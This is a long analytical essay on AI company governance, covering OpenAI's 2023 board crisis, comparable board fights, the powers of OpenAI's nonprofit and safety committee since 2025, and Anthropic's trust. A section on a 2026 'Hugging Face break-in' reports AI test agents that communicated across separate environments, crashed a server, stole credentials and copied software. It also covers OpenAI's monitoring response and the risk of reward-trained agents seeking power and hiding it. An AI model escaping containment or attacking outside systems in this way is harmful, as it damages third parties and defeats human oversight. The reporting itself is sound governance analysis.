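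Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from. The summary mentions several WilmerHale briefings to the committee but no written report. Its conclusion was close to what Lightcap had told staff in November. Lightcap may have been well informed, but without seeing the evidence, outsiders could not tell how far the review had gone beyond management's first explanation.

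The committee also had an interest in the outcome. If WilmerHale had found that Altman had to be removed, the new directors would have faced the same staff, investors and supplier that had defeated the old ones. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the review "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore confidence among investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*.

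The review of Altman's removal was probably more than a showpiece, since it confirmed that the announcement about his candour was accurate and that the directors had the right to remove him. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes correspond to problems the old board had complained about, such as learning late that Altman owned the Startup Fund. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

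The review gave the new board the careful procedure that its predecessors had lacked, but it gave the public few additional reasons for the dismissal. It has still shaped how people remember the crisis. In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cited the finding that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, while noting that the precise dynamics "remain contested".

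### Would disclosure have helped?

One argument that the directors should have said more is that nearly all the staff took sides without seeing the evidence. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that senior leaders had raised concerns about Altman, and that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. If the directors had described these problems, some employees might have recognised them, especially if Murati had backed up the directors, as Toner wanted.

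Staff also cared about more than getting Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified as a witness for Musk that she worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Employees like her might have listened to the directors' case, though her concern does not mean that she would have supported the dismissal.

The main evidence on the other side is that Murati and Sutskever, who knew more about the allegations than almost anyone, both ended up supporting Altman's return. Murati has not changed her mind. At a conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. If the evidence against Altman was not enough to keep the support of the people who had collected it,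 it would probably not have persuaded employees who also had a share sale to protect.

Disclosure would also have started an argument the directors might have lost. Altman had answers to several complaints, including those about ChatGPT's release and the Startup Fund. Sutskever had not checked some of his most damaging claims, and now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Defending such claims in public could have made the directors look careless as well as secretive.

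Murati and Sutskever changed sides because they feared that OpenAI would collapse, and that fear grew as colleagues who had not seen the evidence rallied to Altman. Their reversal is good evidence that the allegations were not enough to keep people on the board's side once a walkout seemed likely. It is much weaker evidence of how staff would have reacted if the board had given them specific examples on Friday, when it announced the dismissal. The board probably lost more by having no explanation ready at the start than by refusing to give one later.

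They could have cited one example without exposing Murati, the unapproved additions to GPT-4 that Toner had discovered herself. OpenAI shared the safety board with Microsoft, so Nadella had his own reasons to care whether Altman had misreported its decisions. A single dispute from a year earlier would probably not have turned Microsoft against Altman, especially as Microsoft had itself bypassed the safety board for its test in India. But it would have given Nadella something specific to ask Altman about before offering him a job.

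## Whether the OpenAI board was bound to lose

A better explanation on the first day might have gained the directors some time. Whether it could have kept Altman out for good depends on why they lost. Some observers think any board in their position would have failed because the charity relied so heavily on Microsoft. Others blame these directors for acting hastily and without a plan. Arguably, the directors partly won, since Altman came back on terms he had at first resisted.

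### The structure or the directors?

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quotes Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who thought OpenAI's structure had been "basically a time bomb" since Altman's first deal with Microsoft in 2019. Kahn argued that OpenAI had in effect handed Microsoft control, regardless of the formal documents, by depending on it for most of its cash and computing. He wrote that Altman's return would prove that the structure had failed.

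Altman's return cannot by itself prove that the board was bound to lose, because unprepared directors could also fail within a workable structure. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at company meetings, put more emphasis on the directors than on the structure. Its *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), published the day OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, described a board that knew a great deal about the risks of new technology and little else. The directors seemed "oblivious to the motivations" of investors and employees, though the firm accepted that they might have been doing their duty to the mission.

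Later testimony supports Glass Lewis. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and said the board was inexperienced "in board matters". According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the directors had no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers before they acted.

The board acted hastily partly because its majority was narrow. Sutskever had waited at least a year for a majority that was not friendly to Altman, and in November 2023 it had four of the six directors. Altman could have ended it by winning over one of them. With a safer majority, the board could have spent months confronting him, checking the evidence and looking for a successor.

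### Emmett Shear and the Anthropic talks

The directors first chose Murati to replace Altman. She began working to bring him back, and the board replaced her with Shear before the weekend was over, according to 凤凰网科技. Shear had never worked at OpenAI. He took over on Sunday night, and by the end of Monday nearly all the staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

In a public post on Monday, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator and produce a report within 30 days. He also said the board had handled the dismissal very badly. The inquiry was a sensible offer and might have persuaded some staff to wait if the directors had made it on Friday. By Monday, the board's own appointee was publicly agreeing with the staff's main complaint. Shear held the job for about two days, too short a time to show whether he could have run the company. He had no way to replace the researchers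 or guarantee the share sale.

According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner testified that the directors considered a merger with Anthropic while all of OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign. The merger would have brought in a whole leadership team and a second group of researchers, so OpenAI could have continued even after losing many of its own leaders and researchers.

Accounts differ on who suggested a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, Palazzolo cited a person with direct knowledge who said that the board approached Anthropic in an effort to persuade Dario Amodei to become OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei quickly declined because of his position at Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he did not know which side made contact first. He recalled Toner telling the other directors about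 a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and remembered her as the director who most supported it. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

The directors then held a call with Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president) and at least one other person from the company. Sutskever said the Anthropic side was excited but raised "practical challenges", and the discussions ended "extremely briefly" afterwards. He did not know what the challenges were. The Marketing AI Institute guesses that they involved the two companies' agreements with investors.

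That guess is plausible. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 listed mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft would have had to let a rival backed by Amazon and Google take over a lab it had spent billions on, while Microsoft was offering to hire the lab's staff. The merger might have made the board less dependent on OpenAI's researchers, but the board probably could not have completed it without Microsoft's approval.

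### Letting the company fail

The directors' remaining option was to refuse to reinstate Altman and accept the consequences. Sutskever recalled that when OpenAI's executives warned that this would destroy the company and contradict its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it "even more directly than that", but he was speaking almost two years later and did not give her exact words.

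The answer Sutskever attributed to Toner is hard to fault in principle. The charity exists to benefit the public, and the company is a means to that end. If the company did more harm than good, the charity's directors would have a duty to stop it. The executives could reply that a charity with no lab would have no influence over how anyone else developed AI. Which side was right in November 2023 depended on how dangerous OpenAI was under Altman, on which the directors had published no evidence, and on what its staff would do next.

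If the directors had truly been willing to let OpenAI collapse rather than take Altman back, the bargaining would have changed. Staff can increase the pressure by adding names to a letter threatening to leave, and a supplier can add to it by threatening to withhold computing. But together they can threaten nothing worse than the loss of the entire company, which the directors would already have been willing to accept. OpenAI's employees and investors also had a great deal to lose, so they would have had reason to offer the directors better terms.

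The directors had trouble making anyone believe this. They had appointed two interim chief executives and talked to Anthropic about a merger, which suggested that they very much wanted OpenAI to survive. They were also divided. Sutskever disagreed with Toner about the mission, and he made the board's split public when he signed the staff letter. The other three could still outvote him, but only if each of them held out as the damage grew.

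The directors also faced legal pressure. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said an OpenAI lawyer warned her that the dismissal might cause the company to collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. The warning seems overstated, since her duties were to the charity and its purposes. But a director may not feel able to ignore such a warning during a crisis.

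A director who says openly that the lab's collapse would be acceptable may help cause it by giving undecided employees a better reason to look for another job. A threat to let OpenAI collapse was also harder to sustain in 2023 because much the same research could have continued at Microsoft, which had no duty to the charity's mission. Even a director who thought OpenAI was harmful might therefore have preferred to keep some control over it.

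### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

Two different boards of the American supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed the same chief executive, which makes the company an unusually good test of how much preparation matters. Market Basket has 90 stores in New England, more than 30,000 employees and revenue of almost $8 billion a year. Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founders, became chief executive in 2008. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, describes both disputes.

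| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders behind the board | His cousins' branch of the family, plus a relative who had just changed sides | His three sisters, with about 61 percent of the shares |
| Time from winning a board majority to acting | Weeks at most | About a year and a half |
| First step | Immediate dismissal | Suspension with pay, for him and his closest allies |
| Response | Employees walked out, customers boycotted, suppliers refused orders and all the stores eventually closed | His side ran a publicity campaign, promoted calls for a boycott and visited stores to rally staff |
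| Result | He and his sisters bought out the cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned | The board dismissed him in September, and the court upheld its decision |

The 2014 employee revolt at Market Basket nearly bankrupted the supermarket chain. A majority of its shareholders had supported the chief executive's dismissal, so OpenAI's directors might have lost even with shareholder support. The revolt also shows that employees do not need rare skills to defeat a board. Supermarket managers are easier to replace than AI researchers, but it is still hard to replace most of them at once.

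The directors who confronted Demoulas a decade later had that revolt in mind. In August 2024 they asked him in writing to let them see budgets, approve projects costing over $10 million, hear from other managers and plan for his successor. They also asked that the company not celebrate the walkout. He made almost no progress on any of these requests. In January 2025 he went around the boardroom asking each director whether they would fire him.

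The directors then began planning to remove Demoulas. Jay Hachigian, one of the three, asked a retail executive whether he would serve as interim chief executive. Hachigian and a colleague also asked a retired company executive whether staff would walk out again, and he doubted it. In April two people told them that Demoulas's lieutenants were urging employees to choose sides. Demoulas gave staff a $15 million bonus in recognition of 2014 without telling the board. The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, then formed a committee that excluded a director they expected to warn Demoulas. They suspended him on 28 May.

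OpenAI's directors did little of this. Sutskever assumed that the staff would not feel strongly, whereas the Market Basket directors tried to find out how their employees felt. The Market Basket directors also started with a suspension, which gave employees a reason to wait for the result of an investigation. A group of executives kept the stores running, and the finance chief became interim chief executive after the dismissal. In April 2026 Laster found that the company was "performing well".

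The Market Basket directors made mistakes too. They did not check the reports of a planned walkout, and one of them repeated a damaging second-hand claim about Demoulas to a newspaper. The law firm that investigated him was also advising the directors. Sutskever's reliance on second-hand evidence was a weakness, but the Market Basket case suggests that a board can survive that if it has prepared in other ways.

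By the time of the trial, nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Demoulas, only whether they had used it in good faith. Laster decided that they had. He accepted that Demoulas ran the business well but ruled that directors could also consider his resistance to oversight. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, adds that Delaware directors have no general duty to warn a chief executive who might use the warning to block his removal, as long as they do not deceive him. OpenAI's charity is also a Delaware corporation, so its directors' secrecy was probably not a legal problem in itself, although they still had to follow the bylaws on notice.

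Preparation does not explain the whole difference between 2014 and 2025. In 2014 Demoulas's sisters helped him buy out his opponents, but in 2025 they opposed him, and he owned only about 28 percent of the shares. The sisters could also replace any director who wavered, so the board could confront him for nine months without losing its majority. Altman had a vote on OpenAI's board and needed to change only one other member's vote. Market Basket's employees also had no equivalent of Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology and offered to hire its entire workforce.

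### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charitable foundation, used its control over a much larger company, the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, without provoking a revolt. Novo Nordisk employed about 78,400 people in August 2025. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025), it owns more than 25 percent of the company's shares and has more than 70 percent of the votes.

In the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk's board proposed adding a few directors with new skills, but the foundation wanted much larger changes, and they could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that seven of its twelve directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund, who cited the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". On 14 November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, to replace him.

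The foundation's legal right was no stronger than that of OpenAI's charity, which had sole control over who managed its business. But the foundation had its own investment company, Novo Holdings, and Novo Nordisk made large profits, so neither the foundation nor the drugmaker had to win over new investors every year to survive. Kasim Kutay, chief executive of Novo Holdings, already sat on Novo Nordisk's board and stayed on it, so the foundation could learn about the company from its own people as well as from management.

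It also had experienced replacements. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, according to the Deccan Herald. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined its board as an observer when the company changed its chief executive earlier in 2025. He therefore had time to study its problems before he took over. The day the foundation nominated him, Novo Holdings named Lars Green, a former finance chief of another company in the group, to replace him as its chair. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had to find a chief executive over a weekend.

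The largest difference is that the foundation publicly supported the chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and his plans, rather than trying to remove the people who ran the company. Employees had no popular boss to defend, and losing seven part-time directors does not stop a company from making drugs. Novo Nordisk had replaced Doustdar's predecessor only months before, but that was after what Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) called a slump in the shares, and a chief executive has fewer defenders after a slump. The case therefore shows that a foundation can overrule a company's board, but not that it could dismiss a successful chief executive whom nearly all the staff wanted to keep.

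Sørensen's appointment also had a drawback, because he remained chair of the foundation and now leads both the company's board and the body that is supposed to judge it. He promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, but a foundation that supplies the company's leaders may find it harder to criticise them.

### What preparation could have changed

OpenAI's directors could have copied some of this without anyone's permission. They could have hired their own lawyers and communications advisers, confidentially approached a possible interim chief executive, and suspended Altman during an investigation. Before relying on Murati, they could also have asked whether she would support them publicly.

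The directors could not quickly have made OpenAI profitable, found another source of computing power or cancelled Microsoft's licence. Suspending Altman would also have worried the investors who were about to buy employees' shares, and Microsoft could still have offered him a job.

To keep Altman out, the directors probably needed Murati to defend the decision, Microsoft to wait and most of the senior researchers to stay. If, to use invented figures, each of these had a 30 percent chance without preparation and a 70 percent chance with it, preparation would have raised the chance of all three from under 3 percent to 34 percent. This treats the three as independent. Murati's support would probably have made the others more likely, so the true chance could have been higher. The example still illustrates why the structural explanation is the stronger one. The board's mistakes made a difficult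 fight almost hopeless, and better directors might have won, but even a well-prepared board would probably have lost.

### How much the directors kept

The staff did not get everything they had asked for. They had demanded that every director resign and had proposed Taylor and Hurd as new directors, but D'Angelo stayed and only Taylor joined. Half the old board had worked for the company, but none of the three directors who took over did. The outgoing directors also secured an investigation, even though nearly all the staff had signed the letter against them.

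These were real concessions, and the directors won them partly by refusing to resign on Monday. But they had set out to remove Altman as chief executive, and they failed. Most of the concessions were also temporary. The investigation left Altman in his job, and he was back on the board within four months. Toner and McCauley, who had discovered some of the gaps in what he told the board, had left the board, and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024.

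D'Angelo's seat has lasted longer. He was still a director of the charity in May 2026, and Brockman had not returned to its board. OpenAI also kept the stronger conflict-of-interest policy and the whistleblower hotline adopted after the investigation. Those changes could help a later board discover a problem sooner, but they did not give it another source of computing or a successor the staff would follow. The new directors would therefore have faced much the same threats if they had tried to dismiss Altman in 2024.

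## OpenAI's nonprofit since 2025: new powers backed by state attorneys general

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and the investors all wanted Altman back, and each could put pressure on the directors to reinstate him, but nobody could put similar pressure on them to refuse. Since October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have held commitments from OpenAI that they can enforce in court.

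### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to hold directors to it. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's charity, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, even if it is incorporated elsewhere.

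Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to help. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it dropped its plan to end the charity's control of the business. The two officials then negotiated the terms of the new structure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out those terms, and Jennings secured very similar commitments a day later.

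Both attorneys general could already sue directors who betrayed the charity's mission, but they would have to prove a breach of broad duties. The memorandum contains specific promises. A San Francisco court settles any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It must make some of the charity's directors available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company available every quarter.

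An invented example shows how the threat of a state lawsuit could change a decision. Suppose the charity's directors think a profitable model is too dangerous to release. On a scale of harm to themselves, they rate the conflict with staff and investors from halting it at 30 and their regret from releasing it at 5, so they release it. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a state would sue them for releasing it, which they rate at 120. The expected harm from release rises to 5 + 30 = 35, so they halt the model. If the chance of a lawsuit is only one in ten, the expected harm is 5 + 12 = 17, and they release it. The state's influence therefore depends heavily on whether it finds out what the directors knew.

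*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could enforce directors' duties. The memorandum partly addresses that problem by requiring the charity to pay for outside experts whom Bonta's office hires. This applies only when the experts review a few major changes, such as a change of control, and not when they monitor safety.

### The right to choose the company's directors

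As long as the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds its Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but it is not the only shareholder that can. The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint.

The other shareholders could remove at most three of the current nine directors each year, and Not For Private Gain notes that organising a shareholder vote is much harder than holding a board vote. Shareholders could therefore punish a few directors for being too strict about the mission, but could not appoint their own directors.

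The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares that carry votes on directors. These approvals protect the Foundation from losing control through a series of small changes. The Foundation could still agree to give up control, but it would have to notify Bonta's office 21 days in advance. Bonta could not veto the change, but he would have time to go to court.

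Class N shares can protect executives as well as the mission. According to Nolan's *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (2025), OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity in February 2025 to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their right to choose the company's board would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

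### The safety committee's veto

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member until that September. Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to make safety changes. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

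Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The boundaries of these powers are unclear. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. Bracy notes that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Releasing a model presumably counts, but it is less clear whether signing a military contract does, or adopting a new model design whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

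Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, a group of employees assesses a model's risks and the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether to release it, according to Stokel-Walker. The committee does not make this decision but can then object to it. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow.

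### What the charity gained and lost

The table compares the charity's position now with its position when it dismissed Altman. The current rule on dismissing the chief executive comes from Schizer's analysis for Musk's side, as reported by Shopifreaks.

| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | The charity managed it through a subsidiary | The charity appoints the directors who manage it |
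| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the charity's directors | Two thirds of the company's directors who are not employees |
| Stopping a release | Part of the general right to manage | A specific power of the safety committee |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the charity | No separate right |
| Financial stake | About 2 percent, reportedly, plus all profits above the caps | About 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |
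| Staff and models | Held by the company | Held by the company, which must supply what the charity reasonably needs |
| Enforcement by the states | General charity law | Charity law and specific commitments |

The charity has lost much of its formal control. It used to have the right to manage the whole business, including contracts, prices and lobbying. Now it has a direct say mainly over safety and security, and must influence everything else through the directors it appoints.

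Its remaining powers may be easier to use, however, because smaller demands give other people less reason to use their leverage. In 2023 the directors' main way of changing OpenAI's course was to dismiss Altman, which led nearly all the staff to threaten to leave. Few researchers would resign because a committee delayed a model by a month, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer them jobs.

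The company still employs the researchers, earns the revenue, signs the computing contracts and tests the models. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court, but they cannot make researchers stay or give the charity computing power. The new structure therefore does little to help a board that wants to remove a popular chief executive, and the two-thirds rule makes removal harder.

### $167 billion and very few staff

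The charity began 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of the year it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the charity's tax filing. The total of $167 billion makes it the largest US charity by estimated assets.

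Nearly all of this wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. The Foundation would have to sell shares before it could use the wealth to run a rival lab or buy computing power, and a decision that hurt the company would reduce the Foundation's wealth. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant, which depends on a tenfold rise in the share price, could also lead the safety committee to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

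The size of the Foundation's current staff does not seem to be public. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, so it apparently had no full-time employees when it held $167 billion at the end of 2025. It has since hired people to lead its grantmaking, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In September it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company.

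Lack of money does not explain this. Paying fifty experts $1 million a year each would cost the Foundation $50 million annually, or 0.03 percent of its assets. The memorandum also requires the company to provide the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The directors may not think the Foundation needs such staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Company employees may be giving the committee help that OpenAI has not disclosed. But employees who report to the chief executive are a poor substitute for the committee's own staff if he and the committee disagree.

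### Two formal delays

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases many other times. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the committee can influence OpenAI, although Kolter was describing his own committee's work. He gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how hard the decisions were. If the company's safety staff also wanted more time, the lack of pushback would show little about what would happen if Altman strongly disagreed.

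### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest post-restructuring safety failure began inside OpenAI's test systems, before the committee had any release to halt. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events in its September report, using OpenAI's disclosures and outside investigations. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were communicating, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

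About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private software. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee could not have used its veto without knowing about them, but if it did know, it had the authority to act, because the memorandum covers safety practices in developing models as well as releasing them. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

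Part-time directors could not have watched thousands of agents themselves. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. The new system sends the most urgent alerts to the company's safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Only the company has the staff and computing for this work, so the committee depends on it to monitor the agents and report what it finds.

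### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI slowed its own work twice after the break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful actions. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

The announcement did not identify who had made the decision or mention the committee. Altman presented the slowdown as the company keeping its word, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The government does not seem to have ordered the slowdown either. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI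 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

There is no good public evidence that the committee ordered either pause. It may have pressed for them privately, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it can cause delays just by asking questions. But the pauses mainly show that OpenAI's executives were willing to slow down after a public failure, and leave open whether the Foundation could have made them do so.

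The August pause was expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Executives who accept such expense and delay when they agree with a pause might resist a pause that the committee demanded against their advice.

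### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI safety. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them.

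Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thought AI might soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress enormously. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but warned that these estimates were subjective.

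He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that people should judge the company by results they could verify, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized its safety practices.

Christiano gives the committee technical knowledge that most of its earlier members lacked, and he can talk to researchers as a former colleague. He also has some leverage of his own, because if he resigned and said publicly that OpenAI had ignored the committee, he would damage the company's reputation with staff, regulators and perhaps investors. He declined to endorse OpenAI when he joined, which made it easier for him to criticise the company later.

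His other work may limit the time he can give the committee. He was still a government adviser when he joined, although he promised that in that role he would take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.

### Two directors out of eleven

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano became that director several weeks before the deadline. The Foundation's other nine directors, including Altman, still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics published a year after the deal, grants that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but argues that it missed the intent.

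The nine directors have to judge the company on the charity's behalf while also running it for the shareholders. Many also have outside business interests. The website points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. Not For Private Gain adds that the two bank chief executives who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These interests give several directors reasons to avoid a fight with the company, though they don't prove that any director has put private interests first.

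Even two independent votes could matter in a close dispute. The company's board has eight directors who are not employees, so under the two-thirds rule six would have to agree to dismiss Altman. Suppose only four do, but Kolter and Christiano side with them on the Foundation's board. Together they would have six of that board's eleven votes. If it can still act by a simple majority, they could remove the four objectors from the company's board, and the remaining directors could dismiss Altman.

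Replacing half of the company's outside directors would be slow and very visible for the Foundation. In 2023 four directors' signatures were enough to remove Altman, and he was still reinstated. His supporters would have far longer to organise while the Foundation replaced directors.

The best defence of the new structure is that it improves on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have reduced the charity to giving grants. Ellen Aprill, one of the scholars who had defended the original structure, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms offered stronger protections than the earlier proposals. But she worried about directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

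Not For Private Gain similarly called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though a loss compared with the pre-2025 structure. Both judgements are fair, because the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from removing the charity's control but accepted a narrower form of it. They also left that control mostly to directors who share responsibility for the company.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

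Directors without their own staff need employees to tell them about problems, as one employee told McCauley about Microsoft's test in India. Korbak and the other safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 sent the committee their letter about how their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says these contacts were part of their jobs and that Balesni coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported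 it within minutes.

OpenAI, however, said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because the relevant messages and policies are internal. The researchers said the policies for working with outside investigators were still being written at the time, which would make an honest misunderstanding more likely.

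The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside experts. The memorandum does not expressly empower the committee to reverse dismissals, but the committee's authority over safety practices could reasonably extend to how employees report concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the committee will learn less if staff think they could be fired for talking about safety.

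### California goes to court

Bracy's coalition learned through a public records request that California was investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in became public. In September 2026 the attorney general's office announced that it was investigating the break-in itself. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

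The memorandum did not prevent the state from suing, because Bonta's office had reserved all its rights and the agreement left other litigation unaffected. The lawsuit shows that the state is willing to penalize OpenAI for taking too little care, whereas in 2023 nobody penalized the directors for giving in.

A court case is still a slow way to control an AI company. California sued about four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had paused and resumed its largest training runs. The reported allegation concerns the company's safeguards, so a ruling may not decide whether the Foundation's directors properly oversaw those safeguards. But the case could reveal documents showing what the committee knew before the break-in, as Musk's lawsuit did for the events of November 2023.

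## Anthropic's trust: the right to elect directors without owning the company

OpenAI's charity owns about a quarter of the company it oversees, and most of its directors also help run that company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, keeps ownership, oversight and management further apart. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust is not a charity or an owner in the usual sense. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the arrangement so that the trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic.

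### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | The seven founders jointly (one share) | 50.1 percent of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
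| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | The remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
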